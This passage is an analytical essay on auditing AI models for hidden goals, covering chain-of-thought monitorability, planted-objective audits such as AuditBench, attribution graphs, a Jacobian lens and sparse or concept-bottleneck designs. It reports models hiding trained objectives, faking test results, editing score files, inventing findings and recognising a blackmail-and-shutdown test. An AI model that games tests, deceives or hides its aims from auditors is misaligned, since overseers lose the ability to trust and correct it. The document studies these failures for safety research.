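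In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect. OpenAI says the results show a need to audit models using more than their written reasoning. One possibility is to read their internal activity.

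Part of Astra's design has drawn particular criticism. Kahn describes Astra as a looped transformer, which passes information through the same block of layers several times before writing anything, so each pass can advance the reasoning without leaving any text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of loops to keep the reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to get harder, but for reasons that don't depend on such changes in architecture. Neither the safety overview nor Kahn's article establishes how much of Astra's decline in monitorability comes from the loops.

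Developers adopted long written working because it raised scores, and it also made a model's content more readable. They adopted looped layers to save computing power, and these make the content less readable. Readability was not the main reason for either choice, so the linking premise can hold for one advance and fail for the next, and an idea's usefulness for building capable systems doesn't indicate which will happen.

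Korbak and colleagues, who included Pachocki, recommended that companies consider monitorability when they choose an architecture and document the decision if they release a model without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, because other companies may go further with loops even if OpenAI doesn't. A standard would have to withstand commercial pressure. DeepSeek lost only a little performance by keeping R1's working in one language, but avoiding loops could mean giving up more. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

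## Searching trained models for hidden objectives

If a model's written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to its plans, auditors will have to look elsewhere for its objectives. They can question the model in unusual ways or examine its internal activity. To test these methods, researchers give a model an objective, train it not to reveal that objective, and see whether people who haven't been told the objective can discover it.

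### One planted objective and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025. They gave a model the objective of exploiting the biases of reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during post-training. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) summarises the method. Marks's team trained the model on text that included material about a fictional Oxford study, which listed things that reward models supposedly rate highly, such as chocolate in recipes, poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself, and a reminder to call 911 in answers about law. The team then trained the model to act on some of the listed biases, such as the one for chocolate, and penalised it for mentioning them.

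The researchers left some biases out of the training. One was ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself, which the model did more and more often as it was trained on other biases. This is good evidence that it had learned something like a goal. A habit of recommending chocolate would not explain the change in its poems, but a tendency to do whatever it had read that reward models rate highly would explain both.

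Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three of them found it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively. Auditors did worse in another game that year, in which they had to identify models that deliberately did badly in tests of ability. Sending the models messages and reading the replies was not enough to identify them.

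Four teams and one model are too few to show which tools helped or how often they would help again. A team also can't repeat the game once it has learned the answer.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, avoided both problems by building many more models and using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another gives researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally.

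Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the assistant had behaved that way. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, either with examples of evasive answers alone or by also penalising confessions. Combining the methods produced four models for each behaviour, or 56 in total.

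The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The most useful additional tools changed how the agent prompted the model. With text completion, the model continued plain text without the usual chat markings. With another tool, it wrote the user's next message instead of the assistant's. With prefilling, the agent wrote the first words of the assistant's answer and the model continued from there. These tools made almost no difference when the agent had to write its own inputs. When a second AI model generated many varied inputs for it, success rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user messages and 51.6% with prefilling.

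Tools that worked on the model's internal activity did less well. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. One tool was meant to make the model more honest by adding a direction to its internal activity. It reduced success to 22.3% overall, because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

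Examining a model's internals sometimes made a large difference. One model expressed scepticism about regulating AI, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features about governance and regulation gave the agent a topic to ask about. But it succeeded in 15 runs with two of the prompting tools. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The agent saw an autoencoder feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but it asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

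The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the secrets had been trained into the models. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, the models trained on conversations and given the stricter training. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is most like a future model with a dangerous goal. Sheshadri and colleagues expect some of the difficulty to disappear as agents improve. But the agent was already allowed ten guesses per run, which is generous.

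### Auditing without an answer key

The risk argument is about goals that arise by accident in training. Nobody has a record of such a goal to check an auditor's answer against, and the same is true of Anthropic's cheating model.

Auditors can still test a positive finding. If they suspect that a model is trying to get high scores from reward models, they can predict what it will do in a situation nobody has tried, as with the poems. They can also suppress the part of the model's activity that seems responsible and see whether the behaviour stops.

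A negative finding is harder to interpret. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models have a hidden objective and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 58% of those 20, it misses about eight, so between 9% and 10% of the 88 models that pass have a hidden objective. If it catches only 22%, it misses about 16, and passing the audit lowers the risk only from 20% to about 16%. Researchers know the catch rate for objectives they planted, but they have to assume that the rate for accidental ones is similar.

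Sheshadri and colleagues point out that faults which arise diffusely may be harder to find than those introduced by fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, which changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activity. But diffuse faults could also be easier to find, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models specifically to resist confessing, whereas Anthropic's cheating model, which had no such training that anyone has described, wrote about its supposed goals in its reasoning.

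Most of the 14 behaviours are also habits. An auditor who discovers that a model always flatters users has learned what it does, but not whether it flatters them to achieve some further outcome. To find that out, the auditor needs to know something about how the model arrives at the behaviour.

### Tracing how a model reaches its next word

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. Lindsey and colleagues developed attribution graphs to show these connections, and used them to trace, among other things, how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. They first trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neuron layers using 30 million features, of which only a few are active at once. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a replacement model that does roughly the same calculations with parts that are easier to interpret.

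The researchers do the rest of the work one prompt at a time. They copy the original model's attention patterns into the replacement and add correction terms wherever the replacement's activity differs from the original's. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the next word. They draw these contributions as arrows in a graph whose points are the features, then remove the weak arrows and group similar features by hand.

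For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to test this path in the original model, Claude. When they suppressed Claude's Texas features and put in the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

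The researchers used the same method to study rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, since it produces one token at a time. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted a chosen word at the line break in 25 other poems, and the next line ended with that word 70% of the time.

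Nobody designed this planning, and it isn't part of the training objective, which is to predict the next token. The planning shows that a model can represent an outcome in advance and choose its words to reach it. In another example, a user suggested an answer to a mathematics problem, and Claude worked backwards from the suggestion to invent an intermediate result that would lead to it. But a plan for one line of verse is much more limited than a goal that lasts across conversations. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and say they don't know how a model would represent a more complex goal.

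They also traced the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to please reward models. One feature represented the biases in the fictional Oxford study. In ordinary text, it was active almost only in passages about the study or those biases. But it was active in all 100 short chats they tried, whatever the subject, and in only one when they kept the same questions and removed the chat format. Fine-tuning seems to have linked the model's representation of these biases to the assistant character.

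Suppressing this and similar features reduced the chance of an extra verse about the poem from about 48% to 12%. In an answer about law schools, it reduced the chance of a reminder to call 911 from 42% to 6%, and the chance of a reminder to vote, another bias on the list, from 56% to zero.

When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but the features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly. Several stronger paths led directly from general cooking features to the answer. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but the model had apparently learned to add chocolate mostly as a habit, because its training had rewarded chocolate directly. Someone reading only the model's answers could not have known that the verse depended much more on the general objective than the chocolate did. Here researchers obtained some of the knowledge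 about goals that, according to the risk argument, developers lack.

However, they obtained it from a model whose secret they already knew, so they could recognise the feature. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. When it works, an experienced person can usually get the overall picture of a graph in an hour or two. The researchers warn that an audit with this method would be very likely to miss computations that matter for safety, so finding nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

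### Reading words that a model has not written

A newer method takes less work for each prompt. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the words that a model's activity makes it more likely to write, either immediately or later. Let h be a transformer's activity at one layer and one position in the text. A small change to h spreads through the remaining layers and changes the activity in the final layer, there and at later positions. The researchers measured these effects with the same calculus that training uses, and averaged them over 1,000 passages to get one table, J, for each layer. They can then read any activity in that layer as

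word scores = W · norm(J · h)

where norm rescales the numbers and W is the model's own table for turning final-layer activity into a score for every token. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading. Mathematicians call a table of slopes like this a Jacobian, so the researchers call their tool the Jacobian lens.

Averaging across passages distinguishes directions in h that generally make a word more likely from those that do so only in a particular passage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one direction raises the score for "lemon" by 5 in a passage about cocktails but has no effect in nine others, so its average effect is 0.5. A second direction that raises the score by 2 in all ten passages has an average effect of 2, so the lens links it more strongly to "lemon".

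In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "nine" at middle layers and "seven" at later ones, though neither word appeared in the output. In another test, they asked it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens gave "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

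These directions account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but they have a disproportionate effect on what it can report. For many concepts, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation into the part the lens can read, which was about 6% or 7% of the variation, and the rest. When they replaced the readable part with another concept's, that concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced all the rest instead.

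They then used the lens on a well-known safety test in which Sonnet 4.5 plays an office assistant. The assistant reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. As the model read the emails, before it had written anything, the lens gave words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet 4.5 didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and about two dozen related words, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

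In most of the other runs the model still refused, reasoning that blackmail was wrong, so its good behaviour depended only partly on recognising the test. But a developer who had seen only the original 180 runs would have overestimated how reliably it behaved well. Dubiński and colleagues had shown that a clean result may also depend on which questions the testers ask.

The lens also works on planted objectives. In a model trained to please reward models, the lens produced "reward" and "bias" on ordinary prompts, and in one trained to write malicious code, it produced "secretly" and "trick". An auditor who knew nothing about the training could still use these words as clues, without having to pick out the right feature among millions.

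The lens could still miss a goal, because it reads only concepts that correspond to a single token and because a model can use information without the matching word appearing in the reading. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage about past events and asked for the next word, it chose words in the right tense, but "past" did not appear in the reading. The word appeared only when they asked when the events had happened. They acknowledge that a well-practised bad behaviour might run in the same automatic way.

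Their findings led them to a new training method. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in uninterrupted conversations, though they had not trained it to behave well in them. Removing the newly acquired words from its activity largely undid the improvement. Soares expected researchers who learned how networks work to use that knowledge to make AI more capable. These researchers used it to improve a model's conduct, but a method that shapes what a model represents without stating it might serve other purposes too.

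### What a reading proves

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish several claims that researchers tend to conflate. The weakest is that a network represents some information, and a stronger one is that the network uses it. In human vision, for example, researchers can detect an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people will classify the object.

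A component can also matter to a behaviour without doing what people think it does. A zebra finch stops singing at once if scientists temporarily silence a certain brain region, but its song comes back if they destroy the region permanently. The sudden silencing disrupted other circuits, so it gave a misleading idea of what the region was for. Language models are similarly difficult to study because when researchers delete one component, later ones partly make up for it. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state what operation a component performs, predict what else should change when they disturb it, and then work out how the components depend on one another. They add that the choice of tool affects the result. For example, two sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same activity may divide it into different features.

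By this standard, the appearance of "leverage" during the blackmail test shows only that the model represented the idea. Removing "fake" and related features shows that recognising the test influenced the model's behaviour, but not how the model weighed that recognition against its other reasons for refusing. The evidence from the reward-pleasing model is stronger, because suppressing the same few features changed its poems, legal answers and recipes, as one would expect if those features served a single objective. All of these explanations are still far less complete than the account of the small network that adds numbers.

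### Internal examination before release

Amodei expected checks of this kind to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models and decides how to deploy them. The published examples show a more modest role. Gurnee and colleagues describe several cases from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one. The lens gave "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before its text contained any hint of deception. In another, the model edited a file of test scores instead of improving the system it was supposed to work on, and the lens gave "manipulation" while the model typed the false values.

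The transcripts showed what the model had done. The lens added evidence that the model had represented the act as deceptive and was not simply confused, which a developer would want to know when deciding how to correct it.

Another case comes from the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. An auditor gave the model made-up search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented interpretability advances. The lens produced the words "fake", "injection" and "fraud" when applied to the model's processing of the search results. The model therefore probably left the results out because it had identified them as a trick, though this doesn't excuse the invented advances.

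In all these cases, conversational tests had produced the odd behaviour and the lens helped explain it. Gurnee and colleagues present the readings as case studies and don't claim that any of them decided whether Anthropic released a model.

### How far the field has come

In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models, and it later told the British Parliament the same. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate later admitted, when pressed, that it was untrue.

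Amodei is one of the more optimistic people who know the research well. In 2025 he set Anthropic the goal of making interpretability able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a dependable, MRI-like scan for AI models within five to ten years. Much remained to be done, by his own figures. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

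If the goal is for the end of 2027, Anthropic has under fifteen months left. On the published evidence, it is well short. In AuditBench, the best method found 58% of planted behaviours with ten guesses each, without looking inside the models. The Jacobian lens came out five months after that benchmark and may do better than the tools it compared. But one of those tools was the logit lens, a simpler related method that reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. It gave the auditing agent little benefit on any group of models, although Gurnee and colleagues find that it picks up much of the same structure as the Jacobian lens, less reliably. So a better lens may not be enough unless auditors also get better at using it.

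Google DeepMind's team shifted to more practical goals in 2025. A test like AuditBench suits that approach because it measures whether a tool helps someone find a problem, regardless of how much the tool explains about the network.

Yudkowsky and Soares guess in If Anyone Builds It that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be to deal with the big problems in AI. They don't define a unit of progress, and the two ends of their range differ by a factor of 100, so it is hard to see what result would prove them wrong. Their guess is also closer to Amodei's than it sounds. If the field's progress doubled every year, it would get there from a fiftieth in between five and six years, which fits his bet on an MRI. From a five-thousandth, it would need a little over twelve.

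Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Amodei more about the pace. They doubt that interpretability can catch up at its present speed, because each new generation of models is much more complex than the last. In early 2025, they guessed that the field had about 0.1% as many people as the work on making AI more capable, and 0.01% as much money. Amodei also describes a race, and he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before his own date for a reliable scan. He asked other companies to spend more on interpretability, and supported limits on selling chips to China partly because a lead of a year or two would give researchers more time. Yudkowsky and Soares also want more spending, and once urged a large foundation to put a billion dollars into the field. But they warn that even reading an AI's goals reliably would not by itself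 let anyone change them.

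## Networks designed to be readable

Interpretability tools are applied to whatever training has produced inside a network. Some researchers have changed the network's design to make it easier to read from the start, or to let people write part of its content themselves. If one of these designs also produced the most capable systems, knowing how to build those systems would bring knowledge of what they do, which matters most for systems that capable.

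### Holding most weights at zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes transformers trained so that most of their weights are exactly zero. A zero weight is equivalent to no connection, so each unit has only a few connections. The researchers did this to discourage single units from taking part in many unrelated calculations.

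Training works mostly as usual, except that after each gradient step the program sets all but the largest weights in each table to zero. It keeps fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 is still nonzero in the sparsest models.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and then wrote 20 simple tests in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a program, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each test, they searched for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could do the task while every other part was frozen at its average activity. They usually required a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted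 code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. The nodes are single units and the channels they read from and write to. When the model reads an opening mark, one unit becomes active whether the mark is single or double. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention step uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the place where the text should end. A positive value there makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value a single one.

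Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, and one of these let them predict the model's mistakes. To close a list in Python, the model must detect whether it is inside one pair of brackets or two. It does this by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, one opening bracket in 20 tokens gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.1. But two in 80 tokens give only 0.025, so a long double list should register as shallower than a short single one. The complete model did fail to close long double lists properly, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

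This content knowledge is useful because it lets researchers predict failures on inputs that nobody has tried. But they gained it by examining the model after training. Nobody at OpenAI programmed the model to measure depth by averaging. The design limits how many connections a mechanism can use but doesn't determine what the mechanism is.

A model also does not always use the smallest circuit that can do a task. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple English stories and again usually found smaller circuits in sparse models. He then set a nonsense task, in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" if the sentence mentioned a man and "when" if it mentioned a woman. The search still found about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she".

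In another test, the model had to continue sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The original model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must usually have matched the first person. But the search often returned a circuit that used the second person instead and failed on nearly all of the same-gender sentences.

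Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. He also switched parts off by setting them to zero, and thinks that freezing them at their averages, as OpenAI did, may give more faithful circuits. The bracket result is better evidence than circuit size because the predicted mistakes appeared in the complete model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also supports the design, finding that a substantial fraction of the individual weights left in sparse models can be explained on their own, far more than in ordinary models.

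### What sparsity costs

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, probably because training has more possible connections to choose from. A network can therefore become more readable and more capable at the same time. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability.

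Part of the reason is that AI chips are fastest when they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a table break up the blocks. On the H100, a widely used chip, the units for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Better software could recover some of the lost speed, but Gao and colleagues think that sparse models can never match the efficiency of ordinary ones. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this "a terrible cost". He considers having to train a model specially a drawback, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

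No company competing to build the most capable model would accept this tradeoff, so the researchers hope to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with learned maps that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They suggest doing the same for narrow subjects such as deception or the pursuit of goals.

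Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's forum post announcing the work, asked how it would scale to "the high-level goals and principles used to make important decisions", which presumably need more than a couple of neurons. The difficulty already appears in the bracket circuit, whose parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the quotation-mark circuit. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without examples of the task, and an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such examples. The researchers also concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

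### Routing predictions through named concepts

Guide Labs, a small AI company, chooses the labels before it trains the model. In February 2026, the company introduced *Steerling-8B*, a language model with eight billion parameters that has to pass its predictions through a layer of concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company built it.

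Steerling's developers first used AI to tag millions of documents, and reduced the tags to a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". Another model then labelled each passage of the training text with these concepts. Steerling's loss includes a penalty when the model's concept activations don't match the labels, so the model learns to detect the concepts as it learns to predict text.

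Each concept has a direction, as a feature does. Just before Steerling scores the possible tokens, it rewrites its internal activity as a sum of three parts, so that the score for a token y is also a sum:

score(y) = k · W(y) + u · W(y) + ε · W(y)

Here k adds up the directions of the named concepts, each multiplied by how active it is. u does the same for about 100,000 further concepts that the model learns on its own, and ε is the remainder. W(y) is the list of weights that turns the activity into a score for y. Because the last step only adds and multiplies, anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to the score.

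Guide Labs reported in February that over 84% of the contribution to predictions came through the concept layer, and Madsen and colleagues put it at 87.6% in August. Guide Labs made both measurements itself. The figures count named and unnamed concepts together, so they don't show how much the named concepts contribute. In an invented example, named concepts might add 1.2 to a score, unnamed concepts 2.0 and the remainder 0.4. The concept layer would then contribute 3.2 of 3.6, or 89%, but the named concepts only a third.

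The company had to examine the unnamed concepts after training to find out what they represent, as researchers do with the features from a sparse autoencoder. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that one tracks British spelling, one responds to "you" in six languages, and one responds to broken text encoding.

A name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The calculation would still correctly show how much the concept contributed, but a reader would misunderstand what had contributed. The company checked its names by asking an AI judge whether each concept's label fit the words that the concept makes more likely. Steerling's concepts averaged 3.77 out of 5.

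The larger limitation is that an ordinary transformer still determines which concepts become active. An auditor can see that a concept raised a word's score, but not why the transformer activated that concept. A model that flatters users out of habit and one that flatters them to gain their trust could have the same concepts active. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the entire model. Their design fixes the last step of the mechanism and supplies many of the labels, but it doesn't constrain the model's goals, except by letting a developer suppress a concept that seems to serve a bad one.

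This design adds far less overhead than sparsity. The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters and would account for less than 1% in a much larger model. Steerling scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of using less computing power. Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the layer, and found only a small difference in how fast the loss fell as computing power grew.

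In these small models, the measures of readability improved with scale. The forecast for Steerling, which put the concept layer's share at 91.5%, was a little too optimistic. Eight billion parameters is also modest, as the Llama model that Sheshadri and colleagues used for their audits has 70 billion. But competition might well lead developers to choose this design, because it costs little and lets them adjust a model's subject matter or tone without retraining it. They could adopt it widely and still not know what their models aim at.

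### Writing the objective down

In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, LeCun proposes a design in which people specify the objective itself. The design centres on a world model, a network that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. A person specifies a target state, and a search procedure uses the world model to look for a sequence of actions that should lead to it. A pure language model, by contrast, produces one token after another without any such search.

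Suppose the system controls a chemical plant and the target is a tank at 80 degrees. The planner simulates many sequences of heater settings in the world model and carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to 80 degrees.

This would be a real advance in content knowledge, because in LeCun's design the written target guides every plan while the system is running, whereas a reward used in training need not become what the system tries to get. Of the three ways the linking premise could hold, this comes closest to the first, in which builders specify the content, as Deep Blue's builders did with its scoring function.

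But the builders would write only the target, and training would produce the world model. LeCun says predictive models of this kind don't necessarily explain anything. The system also learns its own description of the world, which by design leaves out details the system can't predict. Training therefore determines what a target expressed in that description means. If the description of the plant leaves out where the workers are standing, the planner can't take their positions into account. LeCun expects the higher levels of such a system to predict further ahead by leaving out more detail, so a plan's long-term effects would be described in the least detail.

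A planner that searches widely will also tend to choose plans that the world model overestimates. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans that are all actually worth 5, and the world model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will typically be about 8.2, and the planner will choose that plan because of the error. The builders might not expect this choice even if they know the objective perfectly.

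LeCun thinks future systems should also predict how reliable their predictions are, which could help a planner avoid plans that rely on doubtful predictions. But he raises this to explain curiosity, where a system takes an action because it is unsure of the result, as a baby drops toys from a high chair to see whether they fall. Someone would have to decide when uncertainty should make the system act or hold back, and put that into the objective too.

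The rules of chess define winning, but for most work it is hard to write an objective. Manyika said that for science or general intelligence we may not know what the objective is. LeCun answered that this is no obstacle, because a system can explore by testing its uncertain predictions. That explains how it would learn about the world, but not how anyone would define a good result for a hospital or a school. A company might train another network to score the results, as developers already do with users' ratings of chatbots, but then the objective would be learned too.

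LeCun says that advanced AI still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs, and that learning from video has proved much harder than learning from text. Nobody can yet examine a system of this kind at the scale of the leading models. If it plans better than language models, companies will adopt it for that reason and also get a readable target. They would then know what they had asked the system to do, but would have to study the world model and the planner to learn how it would do it.

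### Whether untangling a network makes it stronger

Soares predicts that understanding these systems would make them more capable before it helped to align them, because he expects their insides to be a mess of coincidences and hacks, with parts that work against one another. Researchers who want to aim the system at a goal of their choosing would first have to untangle it, and the untangled system would also reach correct conclusions faster and more reliably. He guesses that the capability gains would come first because it is easier to see that part of a design is stupid than that the whole is pursuing the wrong thing.

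He allows one exception. An AI that had already corrected its own design might offer no easy improvements, and people who read it could still see that its goals were wrong, but he thinks it would be too late by then.

Soares's argument reverses the linking premise, going from knowing what a network contains to making it more capable. The sparse models are some evidence against it, because they are among the least tangled language models anyone has trained and are extremely inefficient. Using one unit for many purposes may be a good way to fit a lot of knowledge into a limited number of weights, rather than a mess to clear up. Soares could reply that Gao and colleagues forced their networks to be simple from the start, whereas he means people understanding a capable network and then improving it. Nobody has yet understood a large network well enough to try this.

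Soares accepts Sutton's lesson that general methods with more computing power overtake systems built on people's understanding. He expects the fastest path to more powerful systems to keep revealing little about how they work. But the lesson also counts against him, because if companies can build more capable systems faster without understanding them, the extra capability they gain from understanding may not matter much. It would matter more if progress from scale slowed down, or if a halt on larger training runs left insight as the main way to improve.

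Most of the published results are evidence against his forecast. Researchers have used features to find the cause of a bad character, and Gurnee and colleagues used what they had learned to improve a model's conduct. However, companies have little reason to publish findings that make their products better than their competitors', so the published record is probably biased.

Soares's argument is also stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Researchers might have to understand most of a network to give it a new goal, but only a small part to discover that its current goal is bad. That discovery could be enough to justify stopping, and Soares counts knowing when and why not to scale up a system as an important step.

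He does want people to understand AI systems. He can imagine a world that halts the growth of AI capabilities, tries to understand existing systems fully, and then lets only teams that have shown real understanding go further. Teams could show it by hand-writing small programs that do things previously only trained networks could do, or by predicting strange failures before anyone has seen them. The prediction about long Python lists meets the second standard, but only for one small circuit in one small model.
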